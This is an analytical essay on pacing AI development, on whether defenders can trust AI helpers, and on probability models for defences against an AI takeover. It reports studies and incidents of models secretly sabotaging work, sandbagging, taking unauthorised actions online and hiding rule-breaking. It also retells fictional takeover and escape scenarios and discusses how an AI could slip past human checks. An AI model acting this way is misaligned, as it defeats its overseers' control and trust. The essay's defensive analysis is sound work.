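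In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. The essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would let AI advance only as fast as safety measures do. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

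Anthropic has taken smaller steps on its own. It plans to try a 14-day wait, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety work and more than 100 others are due to follow.

Many critics doubt that such rules would work. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, and he thinks a determined company could easily game its risk reports. Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI as saying the proposals would still let progress speed up dramatically. It also quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has lobbied for would have restricted the government's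 power to block dangerous models.

If only the most careful company slows down, this may barely delay a possible attack, because a rival could lose control of its AI first. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November. Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises them on how to reduce that risk.

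A law would solve the competition problem within the United States, but President Trump opposes binding rules. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. They would need 60 votes in the Senate to pass most bills, and 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate to override a veto. Wiblin expects narrower measures, such as making companies protect their models from theft, to have a better chance of passing.

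On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI among the G20 countries. Under the compact, people would keep control of AI, developers would report risks and incidents, independent experts would check their work, and AI would serve the public good, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Leaders would sign it in November 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham admits the world cannot wait that long to act. G20 agreements are usually political promises with no penalties, and for this one to work, the United States and China would both have to keep it.

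### When a delay helps

If an attack would become possible after four more generations of AI, each taking six months to develop, defenders would have two years to prepare. A 90-day wait before each generation would add at most a year, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would add at most eight weeks. Both would probably add less, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

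Whether the extra time is enough depends on how much work remains. In the earlier example, where a defence needed 4.2 years and the attack was four years away, a delay of eleven weeks would be enough, but it would achieve nothing if nobody had ordered the equipment. Six weeks might let volunteer programmers fix some serious software flaws, but it would hardly help a utility waiting years for a transformer.

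A delay in AI development also slows some defences, such as finding the remaining flaws in software when that requires a better model. A delay helps most when the remaining work is in factories, buildings and clinical trials, which better AI does little to speed up. If companies continue to buy chips and develop new methods during the delay, AI may improve rapidly when it ends, cancelling part of the benefit.

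In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that governments decide in advance what level of automated AI research is too dangerous. If a company passed that level, governments would encourage it to move people and computers from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not sure that slowing down is worth the risk of badly designed rules, so they also recommend steps that would help anyway, including technology to withstand and recover from AI-driven disruption. If companies moved some of those computers to repairing old software, and governments meanwhile bought respirators and spare transformers, an AI-enabled attack would become possible later and the defences would be ready sooner.

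## Whether defenders can trust the AI that helps them

If companies shifted computing power to repairing old software, AI models would write most of the repairs. Models would also help to design vaccines, read wastewater samples and watch networks for intruders. The more of this work an AI does, the more damage it could do if it were misaligned, and defenders might not find out until an attack. But every job takes longer if people keep it from the AI or check the AI's work by hand.

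Restrictions on models already slow people down. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 interrupted roughly 5% of ordinary queries when it came out in June 2026, and sent many harmless biology questions to a weaker model. If interruptions were independent, a project that needed 20 queries would have about a 64% chance of at least one interruption. Those safeguards exist to stop human criminals, and defenders who distrusted the AI itself would need tighter limits and would lose more time.

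### Four ways the help can fail

Suppose engineers ask an AI to search a water company's software for flaws, and it misses one that an attacker later uses. The AI may have made an honest mistake. It may have withheld effort, choosing not to look hard for a flaw it could have found. It may have sabotaged the work by adding the flaw itself. Or an attacker may have taken over the AI, in which case its own aims hardly matter.

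The engineers see the same missed flaw in every case, but the remedies differ. For example, better training reduces honest errors but could make a saboteur more skilful.

Attackers could take over even a well-meaning AI. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research organisation Simula, reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking malicious text that changes a model's instructions. OpenAI's documents on GPT-5.5 recorded a similar decline.

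There is less evidence of deliberate sabotage. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) notes that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of secretly underperforming. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models for sabotage in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of its 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never did so in a combined 200 runs, though most sometimes changed or blocked the work without permission and told the team.

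The researchers adjusted the situation until it produced failures, so these rates don't predict ordinary behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Still, a defender would much rather have a model that interferes openly, since people can overrule it and carry on.

Models have also misbehaved outside simulations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards were off.

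Developers mostly interpret such behaviour as a model trying too hard to finish its task. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes broke rules and hid it. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model was using unwanted means to complete the user's task and had no hidden goal of its own. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found misbehaviour in 2 to 3% of simulated scenarios, and up to 8% when the tester tried to provoke it. One main cause was that the models took role-playing too far.

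This is reassuring about the risk of a plot, but less so about the quality of the AI's work. An AI whose only goal is to finish its task might make a power station's software pass a security test without making the software secure.

Developers' own tests can miss such problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, disclosed that a model trained for long tasks had failed in new ways that the company's earlier tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access to it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its current models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour unnoticed. But the report acknowledges that models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes, and that their abilities could change suddenly as they grow. The evidence supports using today's models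 for defensive work that people then check, but it is a poor guide to whether defenders can trust models several generations more capable.

### The ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes a fictional scenario of what misplaced trust could lead to. An American company called OpenBrain uses 300,000 copies of an AI, Agent-4, to do its research. Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. Honest claims could be distinguished from honest-looking ones only in the narrow range of subjects where answers could be checked, so Agent-4 never became reliably honest. It works hard at most things but withholds effort on the small part of safety research that might expose it.

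AI 2027 describes a scenario in which researchers find worrying signs about an AI called Agent-4, but no proof. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which by then also runs the company's computer security. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims. The successor gives officials such good advice that they hand it increasing power, and by the end of 2028 factories are producing a million robots a month.

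In the scenario, the misaligned American and Chinese AIs propose a peace treaty in 2029 that would replace them both with Consensus-1, an AI they design together. Governments believe Consensus-1 will look after everyone, but it inherits its designers' aims. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen diseases, and drones kill the few survivors.

### Buterin's reply

Vitalik Buterin replied in July 2025 that only the attacker's technology improves in the scenario, an objection he also made about nanotechnology. He left aside whether AI would advance that quickly. In the scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet people's defences against disease stay roughly where they were.

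This argument, like his case about engineered diseases, fails if the hostile AI controls local security everywhere, hacks all the defences at once or persuades people not to defend themselves.

Buterin thinks local control is uncertain, since governments might all depend on one supplier, such as Palantir, or might combine local and open-source technology. He is more hopeful about defending against hacking. He argues that if a hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI could not write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes.

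He concludes that helping one well-meaning company get far ahead is dangerous, because if its AI turned out to be misaligned, nobody else would be able to resist it. Kokotajlo agreed that a single dominant AI is not the only way forward, but he wants an international body to govern AI development because he expects attackers to keep the advantage.

### If the best AIs are all misaligned

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, thought Buterin had overlooked who would make the defences. In *AI 2027*, all the best AIs belong to one misaligned coalition. If some technology threatened their plan, they could fail to invent it or supply a poor version. Demski added that having more companies might not help much, because even thousands of them would train their models with similar methods and data.

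Kokotajlo made the same objection to several of Buterin's examples. He agreed that an aligned superintelligence might make the wearable device Buterin imagined, which would print and inject treatments as soon as its owner encountered a new disease. But if the first superintelligences were misaligned, they could use their lead to buy or ruin their competitors, and nobody trustworthy would be left to develop it. He also pointed out that surviving an attack is different from winning a war, because even if France had unhackable power stations, it would still face an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

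Buterin's argument therefore depends on at least one trustworthy AI being nearly as capable as the best. Demski and Kokotajlo's argument requires that every leading AI is misaligned, and that these AIs cooperate with each other or one of them has removed its rivals.

In the same discussion, the researcher Lukas Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably join forces against humanity and divide the gains. Tom Davidson asked why none of them would side with people instead. A single informer could expose the rest, and people can make credible promises through courts and contracts, while AIs plotting to break the law have little reason to trust one another. Finnveden doubted that people would offer the AIs enough. He also thought that once AIs became capable enough, people could no longer judge which one was telling the truth about the others.

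*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later scenario written in early 2026 with help from Kokotajlo's team, explores that last problem. Two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain, and one of them has an aligned AI. The government orders this AI and Agent-4 to test each other. The aligned AI correctly concludes that Agent-4 is dangerous, but Agent-4 is cleverer and casts doubt on its accuser, so human experts find the results ambiguous. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, but a copy has already escaped. Humanity survives mainly because the AIs reach a deal that gives the misaligned ones three-quarters of outer space.

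The story is not evidence that events would go this way, and its writers deliberately made alignment slightly easier than in *AI 2027*. But it helps separate two requirements of Buterin's argument, that a trustworthy AI exists and that people believe it over a more persuasive one. The real world in late 2026 looks more like this version than like *AI 2027*, with several American companies at most a few months apart. That makes a takeover by one company far ahead of the rest less likely, but it doesn't ensure that any of them has an aligned AI.

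### Would experts notice what was missing?

Davidson doubted that a misaligned AI could neglect the important defences unnoticed. If it missed an insight it should have had, people might notice and train the behaviour away, perhaps removing the misalignment as well. His test for such gaps was to compare the AI's list of defence projects with one from human experts.

Kokotajlo thought that an AI could easily neglect some defence work without arousing suspicion, and compared it with OpenAI. He argued that if the company's leaders cared greatly about preventing a few people from gaining too much power, they would spend heavily on better corporate governance and lobby to make it compulsory for everyone. They don't, but few people treat this as proof of bad intent, because people disagree about what the company should do. Similarly, an AI could run many impressive defence projects but leave out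 the ones that would stop it. Some staff would conclude that it was hostile, but they could not persuade enough colleagues.

Finnveden replied that the comparison depended on who was putting pressure on OpenAI. A few non-profits could not change it, but the US government and most of civil society together probably could, and a company has that kind of power over its own AI. Kokotajlo accepted that the situation would be different if everyone at the company wanted the defences and distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it.

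Davidson's test therefore works only if leaders are suspicious before they have proof, and if people could have thought of the ideas the AI hides. Suppose an AI leaves out three good projects, and experts have an independent 50% chance of thinking of each one. They then have an 87.5% chance of noticing at least one omission. If the AI leaves out only projects that no human would think of, that chance is zero.

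Whether defenders can trust AI matters less for many of the defences discussed so far, such as reusable respirators and spare transformers, because people thought of them without AI. If AI helps carry out these projects, defenders still have to check each result to know whether it did the work properly.

### Six months behind

Kokotajlo feared that an aligned AI six months behind the misaligned ones would lose, because they might think of an attack it had missed or find a way to undermine its defences. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of each other, but he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a careful company by more than three months.

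Davidson thought six months would be fine, because building physical infrastructure takes years, and so would an AI takeover. He also saw this as a reason not to merge all the companies into one national project, because if only one company solved alignment, keeping its AI separate would make the world much safer.

But slow construction helps defenders only if the attacker needs more time to finish building than they do. Suppose a misaligned AI needs three years to build the robots for a takeover, and an aligned AI starts six months later on defences that take two years. The defences are ready six months before the robots, but if they also took three years, they would be six months late. If the attack uses only software and takes a week, it is over months before the aligned AI starts work.

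Davidson's argument is therefore strongest for attacks that need factories and for defences that people have already begun to build. It also assumes that a cleverer attacker cannot get around the finished defence. Both sides would prefer more time. Buterin thinks superintelligence would be less risky if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen now want an international deal to spread its development over many years, perhaps a decade.

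### How much trust each defence needs

In *AI 2027*, training makes the AI honest only about things that someone can check. Defenders could plan for the same limit by giving an untrusted AI the jobs whose results they can check themselves.

| Defence | What the AI does | How people can check it | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air filter or respirator | Designs it | Measure how many particles get through | Very little |
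| Substation controller | Writes the code and a proof | Run a small proof-checking program and read the rules it has proved | Little, if the rules are the right ones |
| Vaccine | Designs it | Test it on animals and people | Some, because a trial may miss rare or delayed harm |
| Wastewater monitoring | Reads every sample | Send in harmless test sequences unannounced | A lot, because it might ignore one particular virus |
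| Network guard | Watches a whole network and blocks intruders | Review its past decisions | Almost complete, for as long as it runs |

A filter is easy to check because it does the same thing every day and cannot choose to do otherwise. If 1% of a large batch were faulty, testing 300 of them at random would find at least one faulty filter 95% of the time. An AI guarding a network may make ten million decisions a year, and a single harmful one could let an attacker in. If reviewers examined 10,000 of those decisions at random, they would have a one in 1,000 chance of seeing the harmful one.

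One commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that an AI might design both a virus and a filter that stops every virus except that one. Such a filter would be hard to make, because filters trap particles according to their size and movement, whatever virus they carry, and testers can try the whole range of sizes. The same trick would work much better with a vaccine or with software that recognises viruses by their genes.

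Thane Ruthenis, another participant, made a similar criticism of proofs. He argued that any tool a superintelligence provided would be "poisoned", even a mathematically verifiable one, because the AI would exploit errors in the proof-checking program or in people's understanding of what it had proved. People can reduce the danger by using several small checkers written before the AI existed, and by stating the rules in terms that engineers understand. No such precaution is certain to work against an AI far beyond human ability. But a bad proof would still have to get past a program that people can study for years, and there is no comparable check on an AI that guards a network.

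Defenders can sometimes reduce the trust they need by having the AI design a defence rather than run it. For example, an AI could write the code for a device that blocks dangerous commands to a power grid without the AI ever being connected to the grid. But a fixed program can't respond to an attack that nobody foresaw. Buterin prefers protecting potential victims to hunting attackers, but Kokotajlo objected that societies deal with murder mostly by catching murderers, because it isn't practical for everyone to wear body armour. Some attacks may likewise require an active defender that somebody has to trust.

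### Experts, rival models and physical tests

Human experts are best at checking whether an AI has worked on the right problem. But they are slow and can be overwhelmed by complexity. In the *AI 2027* scenario, an AI called Agent-4 answers awkward questions about its research with needlessly confusing explanations.

Rival models can check far more work than people can, but they may make the same mistakes as each other. Companies train models on much of the same internet text, use similar methods to reward good answers, and sometimes train one model on another's output. Two models can therefore share a blind spot, or even an unwanted aim, without communicating.

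Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each of two models misses 100 of them. If their mistakes are independent, about ten flaws will be missed by both. But if 50 of the flaws are of a kind that all such models miss, about 53 will be missed by both, and adding a third model with the same weakness only reduces that to about 50.

Recent tests give some evidence that models from different developers share flaws. In the simulation by Lynch and colleagues, models from several developers made unauthorised changes, and the growing weakness against malicious instructions appeared in models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. But almost all the secret interference came from one model, and the rate of open interference varied widely even among Anthropic's models, from 2 to 13 runs out of 20. Using models from different developers should therefore catch some problems that one model would miss, though nobody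 yet knows how many.

Physical tests avoid this weakness because they don't rely on training data shared with the AI being checked. For example, people can use a particle counter to test a filter that an AI designed. These tests are often slow, and each one covers only the properties it measures. People also need to choose the test themselves and read the result on equipment that the AI does not control.

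Most of the defences that need the least trust take years to install, but an attack through software might become possible as early as 2027. Stopping that attack may require AI that works as fast as the attacker and has wide access to networks, which is the job that needs the most trust. Defenders would at least be relying on models close to today's. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in its newest model is still low. Defenders could use such models now to repair software and write proofs, which stay useful after the models are gone. They could also ensure that humans keep the power to disconnect any AI that guards a network.

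## Combining the separate races into one judgement

The overall answer depends on the chance that each defence will be ready in time, how many failures would cause a disaster, and whether the defences tend to fail together. The probabilities below are invented to show how the calculation works, except those credited to a source.

### Five defences at 80%

Suppose there are five defences, against nanobots, plagues, nuclear deception, attacks on the power grid and information warfare, and each has an independent 80% chance of being ready in time. The chance that all five are ready is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If a single failure meant disaster, disaster would be likely even though each defence would probably be ready.

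The 2022 reply thought people would probably survive one failure, unless it was the nanobot defence. A simple version of that rule is that disaster follows if the nanobot defence fails or if at least two of the other four do:

1. The chance that all four of the others are ready is 0.8⁴, or 0.4096.
2. The chance that exactly one of them fails is 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³, which also happens to be 0.4096.
3. The chance that at most one fails is therefore 0.8192.
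4. The nanobot defence must be ready too, so the chance of safety is 0.8192 × 0.8, or about 66%.

The chance of safety has doubled, although no defence has improved. This version is also harsher than the original, which did not include the claim that any two failures would be enough.

### When the defences fail together

Now suppose there is a 15% chance of a common cause that defeats all five defences, such as a hidden flaw in an AI model that they all rely on. If each defence still has an 80% chance overall, it must have about a 94% chance when the common cause is absent, because 0.85 × 0.94 is about 0.8. The chance that all five are ready is then 0.85 × 0.94⁵, or about 63%. Under the 2022 rule, the chance of safety is about 78%.

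A shared weakness makes success more likely because linked failures tend to occur in the same possible futures, leaving more futures with no failures at all. Suppose five colleagues are each late one day in five. If they drive separately, somebody is late on most days. If they take the same train, they are usually late on the same days, so everyone is on time more often.

Running every defence on the same AI would add a new way to fail without removing the old ones, so each defence's chance of success would fall below 80%. The calculation is therefore not a reason to do so. It only shows what someone who already believes the 80% figures should conclude from them.

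Linked failures also make it much more likely that everything fails at once. Whether they help or hurt overall depends on how many failures people can survive:

| What causes a disaster | Chance of safety if failures are independent | Chance of safety with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Any one failure | 33% | 63% |
| The nanobot defence fails, or two others do | 66% | 78% |
| Any three failures | 94% | 85% |
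| All five failures | 99.97% | 85% |

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example in which one working safety technique is enough. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten fail together in one case in ten billion. If they always fail together, they fail in one case in ten, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

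While the common cause remains, the chance of safety can't exceed 85% under any of these rules, even if all five defences are otherwise perfect. Removing the common cause and improving nothing else would raise the chance of safety under the 2022 rule from 78% to 92%, which is higher than perfecting every defence separately could achieve.

The defences also share a risk from faster AI progress, which would make most of the attacks possible sooner. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each defence has a 65% chance of being ready if progress is fast and 95% if it is slow. Each defence's average chance is still 80%, and the chance of safety under the 2022 rule is 65%, almost the same as with independent failures. But that 65% is the average of 37% if progress is fast and 94% if it is slow. Improving a particular defence would not remove this shared risk, though slowing AI development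 would reduce it.

### Would one failure be enough?

Barten and Martin claim that one decisive failure breaks the whole defence, which they call the "single domain theorem". This is true almost by definition, since they apply it only to fields where winning is enough for takeover.

They place their own hope in layers of defence that compensate for each other. They imagine LogiCore-7, a logistics AI that passes its developers' alignment tests and then secretly copies itself to other computers. One monitor detects odd network traffic, and another detects that the AI is using too much computing power. Staff connect the two warnings and cut the AI off. The story is only an illustration, and its layers all defend against a single line of attack. A defence against one kind of attack may not back up a defence against another, since a flu vaccine, for example, does not protect a power station.

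The two ideas are therefore compatible. Suppose an attacker could win by succeeding in any one of five fields, and defenders protect each field with three independent layers that each stop an attack 80% of the time. An attack gets past all three layers in a field 0.8% of the time, so if the attacker tries each field once, the chance that all five hold is 96%. If one field has only a single layer, that chance falls to 77%. An AI that knew which field had the single layer would attack that one.

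RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether an AI could kill everyone with any one kind of attack. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The study did not consider whether an AI would attempt such an attack.

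The hypothesis held for nuclear war. RAND expects some people would survive even if an AI launched all the world's warheads, which number more than 12,000. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

Disease was more worrying, because RAND thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. But a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The AI would therefore need some further attack to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

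RAND also considered climate change. Carbon dioxide alone would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but a few hundred million tons of much more powerful greenhouse gases could. An AI would have to get these gases produced without anyone stopping it. The emissions might be noticed, as happened in 2018, when scientists reported rising emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys ozone. Other scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell, but they had been rising for about five years before the report.

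According to RAND, an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to get people's help and hide the plan, and a way to keep running without people. It would fail if it lacked any one of these, so defenders have several ways to intervene. Some, such as keeping factories under human control, work against more than one weapon.

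*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a response from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI could take control without killing nearly so many people. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and after which a country of nine million surrendered. Once in control, the AI could kill everyone by any method, over as long as it liked. The response also objects that a superhuman AI would not be limited to the three methods RAND chose.

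The comparison with Rotterdam leaves out the German army, which was already defeating the Dutch and could occupy the country afterwards. An AI without soldiers or robots would have to rely on people obeying it. A commenter also complained, correctly, that the response changes the question from extinction to control, but the change matters to defenders because they want to prevent both.

RAND's study agrees with the 2022 reply that a failure in nuclear command would not by itself cause extinction, but it rates disease much closer to nanobots in its potential to do so. If a failure of the pandemic defence were also decisive, the chance of safety would fall from 66% to 57% with independent failures, and from 78% to 75% with the common cause. If the aim is to stop an AI taking control, other single failures might be decisive too. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*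 (2025) reports that RAND still thought AI could cause considerable devastation if people gave it enough access and decision-making power.

### Attacks that combine several fields

An AI could use one attack to weaken the defence against another. A blackout would stop air filters, vaccine factories and the machines that test wastewater samples. A false rumour could keep people from wearing respirators they already had. An attack on food supplies could force isolated communities into contact with others during a plague.

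Suppose the pandemic defence has an 80% chance of working if there is electricity but only 40% if there isn't, and the grid defence has a 20% chance of failing. If an AI attacks both, the chance that both defences fail is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. Someone who assumed the defences were independent and used the 80% figure would calculate 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The 80% figure is also too high as an overall estimate, because the possible loss of electricity lowers the pandemic defence's chance of working to 72%.

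This kind of link adds failures rather than grouping existing ones, so it lacks the odd benefit of a common cause. An estimate for each defence should therefore assume that the others are also under attack. Reusable respirators do well by this standard because they need no electricity.

Even a combined attack might not cause permanent harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step from the first failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence. The harm has to spread, attempts to stop it have to fail, and recovery has to fail too. They add that blocking a step helps only against the routes that need it, and that several routes may rely on the same infrastructure. They do not estimate a probability of extinction. The calculation above treats a failed defence as lost, so it leaves out the chance that people recover before the next attack.

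### Missing threats and double counting

The five defences don't cover two items on the 2022 list, ecological collapse and the seizure of military hardware, or any threat nobody has thought of. If those two items each needed a separate defence, also with an independent 80% chance of success, and two failures among the six ordinary defences meant disaster, the chance of safety would fall from 66% to 52%. With the common cause included, it would fall only from 78% to 76%, because the common cause already accounts for most of the danger.

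The races partly overlap. An AI would probably seize drones or missiles through software flaws, so good computer security protects both those weapons and the power grid. Mirror bacteria could cause an ecological collapse, but if the estimate for biological defences already includes them, they should not be counted again. The greenhouse gases that RAND considered belong in a new category, and its study suggests that some omitted threats could be decisive by themselves.

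One way to allow for unknown threats is to add a single term for "something else", with a probability based on how often people testing a defence found a route its builders had missed. General protections, such as stored food or the ability to disconnect an AI, deserve extra credit because they may work against some of these threats.

Causes can also be counted twice. If each defence's 80% chance already includes the 15% chance of a hidden AI flaw, someone who calculates 66% and then multiplies it by 0.85 to allow for the flaw will get 56%. The correct answer is 78%, because they should have raised each defence's chance to 94% before treating the flaw separately. The same mistake is easy to make with shortages of money or trust, which affect nearly every defence.

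### Multiplying too many cautious guesses

A long chain of separate estimates can make almost anything look unlikely. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an online dialogue, describes a claim whose correct probability is 90%. Somebody splits it into 24 parts that must all be true and gives each an apparently generous 95%, but multiplying these together yields only 29%. To get back to 90%, each part would need a probability of about 99.6%, which few people would feel comfortable giving. A reader adds that anyone who refuses to go above 80% for any of ten steps will always get a low answer, at most 11%.

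Another reader defends the formula and blames two mistakes in how people use it. They treat optional steps as necessary, and they fail to imagine how their views would change if the earlier steps had turned out well. The second mistake is easy to make with defences. If the pandemic, nuclear and grid defences were all ready in 2030, governments would have shown unusual foresight, and defences against information warfare would probably be in better shape than people now expect.

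*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplied its probability estimates for a series of events and got 0.4%. This was lower than its writers had expected, but they kept it partly because some of the separate estimates already seemed optimistic to them. Progress since then makes 0.4% look much too low, but the paper's advice on linked events is still useful. If several events would almost certainly happen together, a forecaster can keep the estimate for the least likely one and set the others to 100%.

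In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith split the danger from AI into a chain of conditions and warned that people may treat them as less closely linked than they are. He also called the result a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some of the conditions were false. In 2022 he put the risk by 2070 at over 10%.

People who expect disaster can make the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes to an event will make the total far too high. For example, if ten mutually exclusive routes each have a true probability of 2%, the total is 20%, but estimating each at 5% would make it 50%. The risk from a long list of possible attacks may therefore look high mainly because many small overestimates have been added together.

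Unaided judgement is also unreliable. People tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will, according to a 1974 passage quoted by Farnam Street. Intuition that the defences will all hold is therefore likely to be too optimistic, while multiplying many probabilities together is likely to give too pessimistic an answer. If the two methods give very different answers, the forecaster should find out which assumption causes the gap before averaging them.

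### Whether an uncontrolled AI exists and attacks

Late defences cause harm only if an uncontrolled AI attacks, so the chance of a disaster is the product of three probabilities: that a sufficiently capable uncontrolled AI exists, that it attacks if it exists, and that the defences are inadequate if it attacks. If these were 30%, 50% and 22%, the chance of a disaster would be about 3%.

But the 22% comes from the common-cause example, which did not assume that an uncontrolled AI exists. If one does, somebody's attempt to align or control an AI has already failed, and the AI that runs the defences may have the same fault. If this raises the chance of the common cause from 15% to 40%, the defences would be inadequate 45% of the time, and the chance of disaster would rise to nearly 7%.

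There is little agreement on the first two probabilities. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that AI researchers publicly acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within ten years, which is too imprecise for defenders to use. Vermeer says that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between zero and 10%, and doubts that such figures help governments. Estimates like these normally already allow for people's defences, so multiplying one by the chance that the defences fail would count the defences twice.

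### Deterrence when an attack might only partly succeed

The defences also affect whether an AI attacks. Vitalik Buterin argues that an imperfect defence can deter a powerful AI. Suppose an AI expects a 50% chance of getting what it wants if it waits, and people would shut it down if an attack failed. It should attack only if it thinks the attack has more than a 50% chance of success. If it knew no more than the defenders in the common-cause example, it would put its chance of success at 22%, so it would wait.

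An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon might attack even with only a 5% chance of success, while one that still needs people to repair its power stations has more to lose by attacking.

Deterrence has a serious weakness, because an AI that could probe networks and read about procurement might find out whether the defences were sound and attack only when they were weak. The 22% is an average over both cases. Defences that an attacker cannot easily measure, such as random inspections of DNA orders, deter best. Keeping everything secret would not work, though, since a defence cannot deter an AI that doesn't know about it.

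The AI might also want an attack to succeed only partly. In Barten and Martin's example, it uses a weapon once and threatens to do so again. To deter this blackmail, people must be able to limit the damage from the next attack, and the AI must believe that they would refuse its demands. An AI that is deterred from attacking may also use the time to become more useful and harder to remove. If Buterin is right, defenders gain time, but they have to use it to finish their defences and find the AI.

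### Updating the estimate

A group that wants to keep its estimate current could review it every three months, and immediately after a major incident or test:

1. **Define the disaster and the attacker.** Extinction, collapse and loss of control need separate estimates. So do a hurried AI of roughly human ability and one far beyond it. Seth Herd, commenting on Barten and Martin's essay, thinks defences like these would work against the first kind but would only buy months or years against the second.
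2. **Estimate the common causes first.** Then estimate each defence's chance of being ready if none of them occurs. At least two people should do this separately before comparing their answers.
3. **Record the reasons.** *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends logging the assumptions, possible biases and quality of evidence behind each estimate, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption did.
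4. **Decide beforehand what would change the numbers.** A region that restarts its power grid during a simulated attack should raise the estimate for the grid. A press release about a plan to do so should hardly change it.
5. **Calculate the result under several rules.** If the answer depends mainly on whether one failure is enough, the group should spend its time on that question instead of refining an 80% into an 82%.

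The fourth step can use ordinary probability. Suppose the common cause is that an AI model is secretly disloyal, which has a 15% chance of being true, and engineers test the model by planting flaws for it to find. A loyal model would pass 95% of the time, and a disloyal one 60% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is disloyal falls to 0.09 ÷ 0.8975, or about 10%, and the chance of safety under the 2022 rule rises from 78% to 83%. If it fails, the chance that it is disloyal rises to 59%, and the chance of safety falls to 38%. A pass changes the estimate much less than a failure because a disloyal model would often pass.

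### Choosing the next year's work

The same calculation can show where an improvement would matter most. The table shows the effect, in the common-cause example, of cutting the chance of the common cause from 15% to 10%, or of raising one defence's chance from 94% to 99% in the futures without the common cause.

| Improvement | Added safety if any failure is a disaster | Added safety under the 2022 rule |
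|---|---|---|
| Common cause less likely | 3.7 points | 4.6 points |
| Better nanobot defence | 3.3 points | 4.2 points |
| Better defence in one other field | 3.3 points | 0.6 points |

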